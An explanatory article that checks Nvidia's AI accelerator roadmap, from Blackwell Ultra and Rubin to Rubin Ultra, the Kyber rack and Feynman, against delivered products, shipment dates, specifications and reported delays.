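# Nvidia's annual AI chip roadmap, from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin and Feynman, as a forecast of compute supply

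## What Nvidia promised, and how to check it

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) roughly estimates that machines containing Nvidia technology made up between 61 and 77 percent of the server market in 2025. Since late 2023, the company has published a roadmap of the AI processors it intends to sell over the next few years, with something new every year. Customers use it to plan. The roadmap is also a forecast, because anyone can later compare its names, dates and numbers with what Nvidia delivered. Since so many AI developers depend on Nvidia, that forecast is relevant to how much computing power they will have.

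### The hardware

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic in neural networks, which is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are still called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they grew out of the chips that draw images in video games. A single piece of processor silicon is a die. The machines that print circuits onto silicon cannot make a die larger than about 858 square millimeters, and Nvidia's are close to that size, so the company builds bigger processors by joining dies. Blackwell, the generation launched in 2024, and Rubin, the next generation, each have two large compute dies. The dies and memory are joined into a package, which is what buyers usually mean by "a GPU".

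The package uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of chips stacked vertically right beside the compute dies so that data travels only a short distance. HBM3e, HBM4 and HBM4e are successive versions. Very few firms make HBM, and a shortage of it can delay everything else. By June 2024 the leading producer, SK Hynix, had sold most of its output through 2025 (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*).

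Engineers give a processor's speed in petaflops (10^15 arithmetic operations per second) or exaflops (10^18). The figure depends heavily on how many bits represent each number. A chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) than on 16-bit ones, and more still on 4-bit numbers (FP4), but with less precision. Nvidia advertised a thousandfold gain in speed per GPU between 2016 and 2024, and The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) attributes a factor of four in that gain to the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

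Nvidia's main product is now a rack rather than a single GPU. The rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, and in the Blackwell and Rubin generations it holds 72 GPU packages and 36 ordinary processors. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest type of connection, lets the 72 packages work almost as one machine. A group of GPUs joined this way is called an NVLink domain. Nvidia says the connections in the Rubin rack run through 5,000 copper cables totaling over two miles. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at these speeds it reaches only a meter or two, so a domain has normally been limited to one rack. Nvidia calls this 72-package design Oberon, and it announced a denser design, Kyber, as the successor.

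Anyone who wants to fill a building with such racks has to start years earlier, with land, a power connection and financing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave this as his reason for publishing the roadmap. Buying an AI data center "isn't like buying a laptop", he told the audience at GTC, the company's annual conference, in March 2025, and customers have to plan their sites two or three years ahead. In Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he gives 1,400 racks for a 100-megawatt site built around Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and 600 kilowatts for a single Kyber rack. At that draw, 100 megawatts would feed at most 166 Kyber racks, even with no power left over for cooling. The two sites need different floor plans, pipes and wiring. An operator who prepares for the wrong rack, or for the right one a year too soon, is left with an expensive, empty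 building. Kyber also called for 800-volt direct current instead of the usual alternating supply, and Nvidia reported that by October 2025 the manufacturer Foxconn was building a 40-megawatt site in Taiwan to that standard.

### The forecast of 2024 and the forecast of 2025

Nvidia introduced the yearly schedule in October 2023, in a roadmap presented to investors. CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors* (2023) described it as a break from releasing a new AI chip every two years. Huang first laid out the plan in full publicly on June 2, 2024, in a speech in Taipei ahead of the Computex trade show. "Our company has a one-year rhythm," he said, according to Caulfield's *‘Accelerate Everything,’ NVIDIA CEO Says Ahead of COMPUTEX*. Blackwell Ultra was to come in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027.

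Data Center Dynamics noted that Huang provided few technical details. Apart from the years, the slide gave little to check about the GPUs beyond the type and amount of memory. Flaherty reported in *Nvidia details GPU roadmap with Rubin HBM4 memory* that an Nvidia director confirmed in August that Blackwell Ultra would have 288 gigabytes of HBM3e and compute faster than Blackwell, but would not say how much faster.

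At GTC in March 2025, Huang replaced this with a more specific roadmap, which was far easier to get wrong. He narrowed each release date from a full year to the second half of that year, gave speeds and memory sizes for the next three products and a power figure for the Kyber rack, and added a fourth generation, Feynman. TrendForce's *GTC 2025* (2025) put Feynman in 2028, with a new kind of HBM and the same Vera processor planned for Rubin. The rack figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025), and the figures for single packages of Rubin and Rubin Ultra come from reports by Wccftech and Data Center Dynamics.

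| Product | Promised in June 2024 | Promised in March 2025 | Promised GPU package | Promised rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 2 dies, 15 petaflops FP4, 288 GB HBM3e | 72 packages, 1.1 exaflops FP4, 0.36 exaflops FP8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Second half of 2026 | 2 dies, 50 petaflops FP4, 288 GB HBM4 | 72 packages, 3.6 exaflops FP4, 1.2 exaflops FP8 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Second half of 2027 | 4 dies, 100 petaflops FP4, 1 TB HBM4e | 144 packages, 15 exaflops FP4, 5 exaflops FP8, 600 kW |
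| Feynman | Not on the roadmap | 2028 | Next-generation HBM, no figures | No figures |

Huang summarized the schedule as "once a year like clock ticks", but the releases alternate between two kinds. Nvidia introduces a new architecture, meaning a new basic design of the processor, every second year. In the years between, it sells an upgraded version under the same name with "Ultra" added. TechSpot described the plan this way in 2024, and Tom's Hardware (2026) still did, even though Huang ended his roadmap segment at GTC 2026 with the words "every single year, brand new architecture". The alternation is a way to spread risk. With Rubin, nearly every chip was to be new, while the rack stayed compatible with sites already equipped for Blackwell.

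However, Nvidia promised a much bigger change with Rubin Ultra than with Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra kept two dies and the existing rack, and offered one and a half times Blackwell's speed and memory. Rubin Ultra doubled both the dies in each package and the packages in each rack, and needed a new rack to hold them. Its 2027 date was therefore the one in the table most likely to slip.

Nvidia's 2024 slide put an 8 beside Rubin and a 12 beside Rubin Ultra, and both numbers count stacks of HBM4 memory. Some press coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Rubin revealed as Blackwell successor, powerful Vera CPU coming too* (2024), misread them as the height of each stack, eight and then twelve layers of memory chips. Zhang (2024), in *The industrial chain update is accelerating comprehensively!*, copied out the full labels: "8S HBM3e 12H" for Blackwell Ultra, "8S HBM4" for Rubin, and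 "12S HBM4" for Rubin Ultra. The Blackwell Ultra label gives different numbers for S and H, so S must be the number of stacks and H their height. The Next Platform read the slide the same way at the time. This reading also fits the 288 gigabytes that Nvidia later confirmed for Blackwell Ultra, which is exactly eight stacks of twelve 3-gigabyte layers. The Rubin GPUs that Nvidia is now shipping, at over 1,000 racks a month, carry eight HBM4 stacks each, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

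In 2024, Nvidia promised that Rubin Ultra would have twelve stacks of HBM4. The current design has sixteen stacks of HBM4e, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Nvidia raised the specification before it had a product to compare with the original one.

### What an NVL number counts

Nvidia names its racks by the number of GPUs in the NVLink domain. It counted each Blackwell package as one GPU, so the rack with 72 packages was the NVL72. In March 2025, Huang said that Blackwell had been "named wrong". He argued that the rack really contained 144 GPUs because each package held two dies. He said he would count dies from then on, but he didn't rename the Blackwell rack. The Rubin rack, also with 72 packages, became the NVL144, and the Rubin Ultra rack, with 144 packages of four dies each, became the NVL576.

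This immediately confused careful readers. Nvidia gave the Rubin Ultra rack a total memory bandwidth of 4.6 petabytes per second. Tom's Hardware divided that by the rack's 576 dies, got 8 terabytes per second "per GPU", and wondered why this was lower than Rubin's 13. It was comparing one Rubin Ultra die with a Rubin package of two dies. Per package, Rubin Ultra was to have 32 terabytes per second, about two and a half times Rubin's 13.

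The new count lasted less than a year. In January 2026 Nvidia launched the Rubin rack as the NVL72. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, told journalists it was "just being consistent" with Blackwell. Nvidia also went back and changed the name in an October 2025 blog post, adding an editor's note that called this a branding change. The rack itself was unchanged, with 72 packages and a promised 3.6 exaflops under either name.

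In March 2026 Nvidia gave the old names new meanings when it said that it would sell Rubin Ultra in domains of three sizes. The NVL72 would use the existing Oberon rack. "NVL144" now meant one Kyber rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages, or 576 dies, which Nvidia had called NVL576 a year earlier. "NVL576" now meant eight Oberon racks of 72 packages each, joined into one domain by copper inside the racks and optical links between them. Huang described the same arrangement on stage, in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). The new NVL576 has 2,304 dies, four times as many as the old one.

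Judging the roadmap by product name would therefore lead to errors in both directions. The NVL144 announced in 2025 would seem never to have shipped, although Nvidia built it and sold it as the NVL72. If an NVL576 appears in 2027, Nvidia will seem to have kept its promise, although the product will be a different machine in a different rack. The safe method is to ignore the name and count packages, dies and racks.

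### Four dates, and like with like

The headline "Nvidia's Rubin arrives" could have been accurate at several points over more than two years, because it could refer to any of four events: the announcement, Nvidia's statement that the product is in production, the first shipment to a customer, and shipment in volume. A fair check of the roadmap treats these events separately.

The second of these, a statement of production, is the most ambiguous. On January 5, 2026 Nvidia (2026) declared Rubin to be in "full production" and, in the same sentence, promised products from its partners for the second half of the year. In January it had working chips. All six types of chip for the rack had come back from the factories, and Nvidia expected volume production of the racks themselves in the second half, as Kampman reported. A statement of production is therefore evidence that the chips work, and it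 may come half a year or more before customers can use them. First shipment is also ambiguous. In March 2026 Huang said that a Rubin rack was already running at Microsoft, but he was talking about sampling, the stage at which customers try out early units. Those early units should not count as a first shipment.

A product shows up in the accounts when it ships in volume. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for a single quarter, a fifth of its data center revenue, which is more than a few demonstration racks could bring in.

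Huang's slides gave only a product and a half-year, without specifying which of the four Nvidia was promising. Nvidia was clearer in its written announcement of Blackwell Ultra, where it expected products to be "available from partners" in the second half of 2025, so first shipment is the date to score. Volume matters more for the amount of computing power in the world. The Next Platform argued as soon as the yearly schedule appeared in 2023 that how often a supplier launches products is secondary when customers want three to five times what it can deliver.

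Specifications need the same care as dates. Nvidia's figure for the Blackwell Ultra rack is 1.1 exaflops in FP4, or 1.4 exaflops with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between products is valid only if it uses the same kind for each. Mixing number formats distorts the comparison even more. Rubin's 3.6 exaflops in FP4 is ten times Blackwell Ultra's 0.36 in FP8, but the gain in either format alone is about 3.3 times. The choice of predecessor also matters. In 2026 Nvidia advertised the Rubin GPU as five times as fast as Blackwell, which is true of the original Blackwell at 10 petaflops but not of Blackwell Ultra at 15.

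The last difficulty is that Nvidia controls much of the outcome it is forecasting. It can put more engineers on a late chip, or ship a small first batch before a deadline. It does not control everything, since other companies manufacture, package and test its products, and it lists this among the risks in its press releases. In the same releases, Nvidia states that it will offer many of the products "on a when-and-if-available basis" and that their timing is at its sole discretion. So when Nvidia meets a date, that is better evidence of its ability to carry out a plan than of its foresight.

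Nvidia can also change its targets, and probably did so before the first full version of the forecast existed. Its October 2023 roadmap had X100 following Blackwell in 2025. In June 2024 The Next Platform identified X100 as Rubin, which was by then scheduled for 2026. (Its March 2026 retrospective equates X100 with Blackwell instead, but Blackwell was already on the 2023 roadmap under its own name, so the earlier reading fits better.) If that is right, the architecture after Blackwell slipped by a year between the two roadmaps, and a scorecard that starts at Computex 2024 will miss the delay. There is a similar question about 2027. In July 2026 the Kyber rack was reported to be slipping to 2028, and Nvidia answered that "our roadmap is intact", according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Both statements could turn out to be true, because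 Nvidia now also offers Rubin Ultra in the older rack.

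## Blackwell Ultra and Rubin: promised and delivered

Two of the four products on Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap have been due so far, and Nvidia shipped both in the half-year it had named. Blackwell Ultra shipped in July 2025 and Rubin in August 2026. Whether these releases amount to a yearly schedule depends partly on the original Blackwell, which arrived late.

### Blackwell's late start

In May 2024 Huang told investors that production shipments of Blackwell would begin in the quarter ending that July, but they didn't. In August Nvidia reported that it had changed the GPU's mask, the master pattern used to print its circuits, because too few of the chips worked. It now expected to start ramping up production in the quarter starting in late October. Huang later blamed a design flaw and said it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

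Dell shipped the first 72-GPU Blackwell racks in November 2024 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, so volume shipments came soon after the first. Production shipments had slipped by about two quarters, but Blackwell was still on time by Nvidia's 2023 roadmap, which gave only the year 2024. A year-long target can be met despite a delay that matters a great deal to a customer with an empty data center.

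### Blackwell Ultra

CoreWeave announced the first installation of a Blackwell Ultra rack on July 3, 2025, three days into the promised half-year. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed that production shipments had begun in the quarter ended July 27. (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025.)

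Blackwell Ultra reached volume within a few months. It took up the same space as Blackwell and ran the same software. Kress said factories had converted their rack assembly to it in late July and early August. By the quarter ended October 26, 2025, it made up roughly two-thirds of all Blackwell revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

On the August call, Kress said that Blackwell Ultra had already generated "tens of billions in revenue", which would put the volume date a quarter earlier. But the product had only just begun to ship, the factories had barely started to switch, and the whole company took in $46.7 billion that quarter. She was probably describing the Blackwell family as a whole, so the October quarter is the safer date.

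Blackwell Ultra's final specification matched the promised 288 gigabytes of memory and 15 petaflops in FP4. But in FP8, which developers still used for much of their training, it was no faster than Blackwell, at 5 petaflops per package. Its power limit rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts.

Nvidia also cut 64-bit performance, from about 40 trillion operations per second in Blackwell to little more than one trillion in Blackwell Ultra. Scientific simulations, such as climate models, often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Nvidia made a similarly deep cut to arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers, a format some developers use to run finished models cheaply. The die was already near the maximum printable size, so Nvidia had to remove other circuitry to fit more for FP4. The roadmap slide listed only the improvements, although simulations that rely on 64-bit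 arithmetic would run more slowly on Blackwell Ultra than on Blackwell.

For those customers, Nvidia now plans a separate GPU that was not on the 2025 roadmap. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the standard Rubin GPU, and will ship in 2028, according to Deutscher (2026) in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*.

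### Rubin and the many meanings of "production"

Nvidia can say a product is in production long before delivering it, because manufacturing takes so long. On the August 2025 call, an analyst put the time from blank wafer to finished rack at 12 months.

Rubin's history shows how far the word can stretch. In August 2025 Kress said the platform's chips were "in fab", which meant that factories were making the first working samples. By November Nvidia had the silicon back, and its engineers were switching it on and testing it. Then came the "full production" announcement of January 5, 2026, which Huang made in person at the CES trade show, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Unveils Vera Rubin at CES 2026*. (Vera Rubin is the name for Rubin GPUs combined with Nvidia's Vera processors.)

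Reporters understood him differently. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) said customers would try out the technology "soon", while Invezz (2026) wrote that Nvidia was already handing Rubin to partners. Bloomberg's account proved more accurate. Tom's Hardware later reported that Nvidia began to increase output of the components only in the spring.

Some people doubted the date in the meantime. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reports that in late June suppliers told DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, that they would complete the product changeover in the second quarter and expected orders to climb from the third. The suppliers were right. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, Kress said that production shipments had begun "earlier this month". For the scorecard, this is the first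 shipment, and it came more than seven months after Huang's announcement.

Even then the wording was loose. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang calling Vera Rubin "now in full production", but further down described the platform as "ramping into full production". If the platform was still ramping up in August, it was not in full production in January. The most charitable reading is that Huang meant the chips in January and the racks in August.

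The August release also named five cloud companies with Rubin racks already running, which were CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Production shipments were at most a few weeks old, so at least some of these racks were probably early test units. Nvidia named the same five companies in November, in the text reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. It also reported that Oracle and Google Cloud had made Rubin systems generally available for customers to rent, which is better evidence of delivery.

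For customers, "production" can also mean that a machine is doing real work. The largest cloud companies put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). (Huang had resigned earlier that month, and Kress was interim chief executive.) The figure comes from one analyst's account, but a faster start is plausible because Rubin was the third generation in this type of rack, and Kress had said a year earlier that suppliers and cloud companies had mastered building and installing it.

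### The first $20 billion

In August, Nvidia forecast about $20 billion in Rubin sales for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Actual sales were $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

Nvidia's forecast for Rubin was almost exact in dollars but slightly high as a share of data center revenue. Nvidia had expected Rubin to make up about a fifth of the total, but it made up a little under 19 percent because the total reached $107.6 billion, about $8 billion more than the forecast implied. The rest of the data center business brought in about $88 billion, compared with $89 billion for the whole business a quarter earlier. In its first quarter, Rubin therefore accounted for all of the growth in Nvidia's data center sales, while revenue from older products and other equipment stayed roughly level.

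Nvidia announced in November that the Rubin rack "has shipped" and called its launch the fastest product ramp in the company's history. It had said the same in early 2025 about Blackwell, which had brought in $11 billion. The claim holds for Rubin only if Blackwell Ultra doesn't count as a separate product, because Blackwell Ultra probably sold more in its first full quarter than Rubin did in its opening one. Data center revenue in the October quarter of 2025 was $51 billion, including $8.2 billion from networking and about $2 billion from the older Hopper chips. That leaves roughly $41 billion for Blackwell. If Blackwell Ultra made up two-thirds of that, it brought in about $27 billion. This estimate is crude, and the timing favors Blackwell Ultra, which started shipping a few weeks before its quarter began, while Rubin started a week or more into its own.

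### Rubin's specification

In January 2026 Nvidia published a fuller specification for Rubin. In the table, the figures are for one GPU package unless marked otherwise.

| | Promised in March 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed, inference | 50 petaflops | 50 petaflops |
| FP4 speed, training | No figure | 35 petaflops |
| FP8 speed, whole rack | 1.2 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB |
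| HBM4 bandwidth | 13 TB per second | 22 TB per second |
| NVLink bandwidth, whole rack | 260 TB per second | 260 TB per second |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read its own memory, rose by about 70 percent. No other figure rose much, and none fell. The package still has eight stacks of HBM4, so each stack has to deliver 2.75 terabytes per second instead of about 1.6. The increase matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read a large part of the model from memory at each step, so the processor is often waiting for data. Blackwell Ultra reads 8 terabytes per second, and Rubin reads 2.75 times as much instead of the planned 1.6 times.

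NVLink bandwidth stayed at 260 terabytes per second for the rack, or 3.6 terabytes per second for each of the 72 packages. Deutscher gives the per-package figure in terabits, which are one-eighth the size, but the packages add up to the rack total only if the unit is terabytes.

Nvidia now lists a separate FP4 figure for training on Rubin, 35 petaflops. The 50 petaflops in the 2025 slide applies to inference with a feature called adaptive compression, which lets the hardware do less work on some data. Compared with Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaflops, the gain is 3.3 times for inference but only 2.3 times for training. Anyone who used the slide to forecast FP4 training speed would therefore have expected too much. The slide's FP8 figure was accurate, with a gain of about 3.5 times.

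Rack power can't be scored, because in March 2025 Nvidia gave a figure only for Kyber. The August 2026 call allows a rough guess. Kress said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs of any one generation, which comes to about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, or 200 kilowatts for every 72, including networking and perhaps cooling. Kress did not tie the number to Rubin specifically.

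### Nvidia's claims and outside measurements

These specifications are theoretical maximums. Customers care more about how much useful work a rack does for its power and price, and Nvidia's claims about this for Rubin have grown quickly. In January it promised up to ten times lower cost per token than Blackwell, as Kampman reported. In August Kress claimed 35 times lower cost and 30 times more output per megawatt than Blackwell Ultra, which is faster than Blackwell.

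The GPU's peak speed did not triple between January and August. Part of the explanation may be that Nvidia was no longer describing the same product. Shortly before giving those figures, Kress had listed a specialized chip for producing tokens very quickly, from Nvidia's partner Groq, as part of the Rubin platform. Kress also named no model or workload for the comparison, so nobody could repeat it.

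Blackwell Ultra's record is a reason to discount such numbers. On the August 2025 call, Kress credited it with 10 times Hopper's energy efficiency at one point and 50 times at another. Three months later, she said Blackwell ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, with 10 times the performance per watt of the H200, a late version of Hopper. For training, she had claimed a sevenfold speedup over Hopper, comparing 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit on the old. In MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, Blackwell Ultra trained models five times as fast as Hopper. The comparisons aren't identical, and both named tests showed large improvements, but the results were at or below the low end of what Nvidia had advertised.

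There is little outside evidence of Rubin's performance. Nvidia said in November that the Rubin rack had shown "leading inference performance" in its first MLPerf results, in the preview category for systems not yet generally on sale. A consortium sets MLPerf's tasks and required accuracy, and competitors can examine one another's entries. But the companies run the tests themselves, on software they have tuned, and Nvidia's summary did not say how large the lead was. Nvidia also reported winning every MLPerf training test, but did not credit Rubin for those wins. The results therefore support the view that Rubin is fast, but not a factor of 30 or the 35 petaflops in training.

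### The interval between generations

The dates are now precise enough to measure the rhythm.

| | First shipment | Months since previous | First quarter of volume shipment | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | November 2024 | | Ended January 2025 | |
| Blackwell Ultra | July 2025 | 8 | Ended October 2025 | 9 |
| Rubin | August 2026 | 13 | Ended October 2026 | 12 |

On both measures, "every year" holds to within a few months. The gap before Blackwell Ultra was short mainly because Blackwell was late. If Blackwell had shipped by July 2024, as Huang first said it would, the intervals between first shipments would have been about 12 and 13 months. Nvidia didn't let Blackwell's delay push back its successor. For a forecaster, this is the most useful fact in the table, because it shows that a missed date in one generation doesn't necessarily delay all the later ones.

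The pace looks slower on a stricter measure, the time a new product takes to make up most of Nvidia's sales. Blackwell accounted for nearly 70 percent of data center computing revenue in the quarter ended April 2025. Blackwell Ultra probably passed half of that revenue two quarters later. A year after that, Rubin was still below a fifth. Rubin probably lagged because more had to change. Factories could convert a Blackwell line to Blackwell Ultra within weeks, whereas nearly every chip in the Rubin rack was new. Nvidia expected Rubin supply to grow over the following quarters.

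Rubin shipped 21 months after Blackwell, the previous new architecture, by either measure of shipment. That is only a little faster than Nvidia's old two-year cycle.

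## Rubin Ultra, the Kyber rack and Feynman: what has changed

It is too early to judge Nvidia's forecast for Rubin Ultra, which it promised for the second half of 2027, but this is the first product on the 2025 roadmap whose promised design is seriously in doubt. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip supply chain, reported that the Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028 and that Nvidia had halved the number of dies in the Rubin Ultra package. Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact. If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia could still ship a product called Rubin Ultra in 2027, but a rack of them might have only a quarter of the promised computing power.

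### How Kyber was meant to work

Nvidia wanted 144 packages in one NVLink domain, connected entirely by copper. Copper has a short reach, so all 144 had to fit into a single rack, twice as many as in Oberon. Most of Kyber's unusual features result from fitting that many packages into one rack.

In an Oberon rack, the compute trays lie flat, one above another, and cables at the back connect them to the switch trays, which pass data between GPUs. In October 2025, Nvidia described Kyber's compute blades as standing upright "like books on a shelf". Each chassis holds 18 of them, with the switch blades behind. A large circuit board called the midplane sits between the two sets of blades. Compute blades plug into its front and switch blades into its back, and copper tracks inside the board replace Oberon's thousands of cables.

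Blade servers have used midplanes for many years, but these usually needed openings to let air through, according to ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge*. The Kyber rack is entirely liquid-cooled and needs no airflow, so Nvidia could fill that space with connectors.

The power supply had to change too. A Kyber rack is planned to use 600 kilowatts, compared with about 120 for a Blackwell rack (Walton, 2025, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). Existing racks distribute power internally at 54 volts. Current is power divided by voltage, so 600 kilowatts at 54 volts would take about 11,000 amperes, more than twice the 5,000 that Nvidia gives as the limit for the liquid-cooled copper bars in its newest racks of the older type. At 800 volts, the same power takes only 750 amperes.

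The equipment that produces the 800 volts stands in a separate cabinet beside the rack. In *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026), Nvidia promised a version for existing buildings in the second half of 2026. For 2027 it promised a larger unit that can supply 2 megawatts to a row, enough for three 600-kilowatt racks.

Nvidia's March 2025 Kyber prototype had 72 compute blades with two packages each, and the March 2026 version had 36 blades with four packages each. Lockwood, who wrote up both prototypes, thought that the new one had lost half its GPU density and wondered whether it was now a 300-kilowatt rack. Both layouts hold 144 packages, so the new layout alone is no reason to expect lower power. Fewer dies per package would be a good reason, and Nvidia did not restate the 600-kilowatt figure in 2026.

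### Why the midplane is hard to make

Every GPU in the domain has to reach every other one through the switches. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report on that year's GTC, counted 72 switch chips in the new Kyber design. Each Rubin Ultra package uses 72 pairs of wires, or one pair per switch. The two wires in a pair carry opposite versions of the same signal so the receiver can cancel interference. The 144 packages together use 10,368 pairs, half in each of the rack's two midplanes.

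The position of Kyber's blades complicates the wiring. In the Cray EX, a supercomputer that Lockwood compares with Kyber, the compute blades sit at right angles to the switch blades, so every compute blade crosses every switch blade and can plug straight into it without a midplane. In Kyber both sets of blades are vertical, so a compute blade lines up only with what is directly behind it. To reach the other switches, its signals have to travel sideways through the board, past thousands of tracks on other layers. Signals also weaken with distance. Patel and colleagues found that the stretch between the midplane and the switch chips was already too long for printed tracks, so Nvidia uses copper cables there.

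A board this dense can fail in many places. If each pair had, for illustration, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect, about 40 percent of midplanes would have at least one defect among their 5,184 pairs. A factory can test a cable and discard it before installing it, but one bad track can spoil a whole board. The connectors are also a risk. Lockwood counted more than 10,000 pins on one face of a 2025 midplane and worried that people would bend some of them when inserting the blades.

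### What SemiAnalysis reported

SemiAnalysis posted its claims on X in early July, and CNBC and other outlets repeated them, so much of the coverage comes from a single source. The firm wrote that the midplane "remains challenging" to manufacture, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* puts the delay at more than twelve months. Nvidia wrote in October 2025 that Kyber would house Rubin Ultra "by 2027", so a slip to 2028 would break that commitment.

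The share price falls that followed the report are weak evidence about the midplane. Ibiden, a Japanese circuit board maker whose largest customer is Nvidia, fell by as much as 10 percent, and Kingboard Laminates in Hong Kong fell 18 percent. But analysts attributed the falls mostly to profit-taking, and Kingboard had risen more than 470 percent that year.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a substitute for Kyber called NVL72x2, which would have placed two Oberon racks back to back. Cloud companies had objected to its unusual shape and the extra work of operating it. Dropping it removed a fallback for Kyber but didn't break a public promise, since NVL72x2 was not among the three sizes of Rubin Ultra system Nvidia announced in March.

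The largest of those three sizes, the NVL576, is in doubt because of its optical links. It joins eight Oberon racks, which are too far apart to link with copper. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to connect them with co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light inside the switch package instead of in a separate plug-in module. In July, SemiAnalysis said that NVLink switches with these optics would not arrive until Feynman. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) concluded that this left Nvidia without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond the Oberon rack.

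Nvidia has a working prototype of the eight-rack system, called Polyphe, built from Blackwell hardware. But it uses plug-in modules, which Patel and colleagues judged made an earlier version of the idea far too expensive. SemiAnalysis had already warned in June that mass production of co-packaged optics could slip to 2028 or 2029, according to Coinlive. It cited cost, the difficulty of integrating the optics with the chips, and the share of optical connections that fail. The firm also expected large-scale shipments of 800-volt equipment in 2028. That is compatible with Nvidia's earlier dates if those refer to first availability. Although Nvidia had called the NVL576 the "flagship" of the three, losing it would probably remove little computing power from the market, because Patel and colleagues had expected Nvidia to build it only in small numbers, for testing.

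The claim about the dies matters most for the speed of each GPU. In March 2026 Nvidia was still promising the original four-die package, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). Within weeks, Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia would return to two dies per package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* gives heat and warping as the reasons. A package bends as it warms because its materials expand by different amounts, and a larger package bends more. SemiAnalysis then reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version, which APH Networks' *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributes to "manufacturing execution concerns".

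The accounts agree on two dies per package but not on how much performance Nvidia would lose. In the Taiwanese account, Nvidia would put the four dies on one board in two packages instead of one, which could match the speed and memory of the original design. Zuhair describes the same plan in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*. SemiAnalysis said only the two-die part remained, with roughly half the real-world performance.

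One later estimate fits the Taiwanese version better. 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026) reports that in August, analysts at Bank of America and UBS were still estimating the cost of a Kyber rack with 144 GPUs and 124.4 terabytes of HBM4e. That is 864 gigabytes per GPU, somewhat less than the promised terabyte but much more than the half-terabyte expected if Nvidia had halved the memory along with the dies. However, the analysts may have been working only from Nvidia's published plans.

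### What Nvidia has answered

Nvidia denied the July report, but only in general terms. In mid-July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the reported Kyber delay, as Shilov noted. Suppliers in Taiwan told DigiTimes that a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or its dominance of the market (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Their opinion could be correct whether or not Kyber is late.

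On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and that Kress would replace him on an interim basis. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said he expected the product roadmap "to continue without interruption". Five days later, in Nvidia's quarterly results, Kress said "our roadmap is on track".

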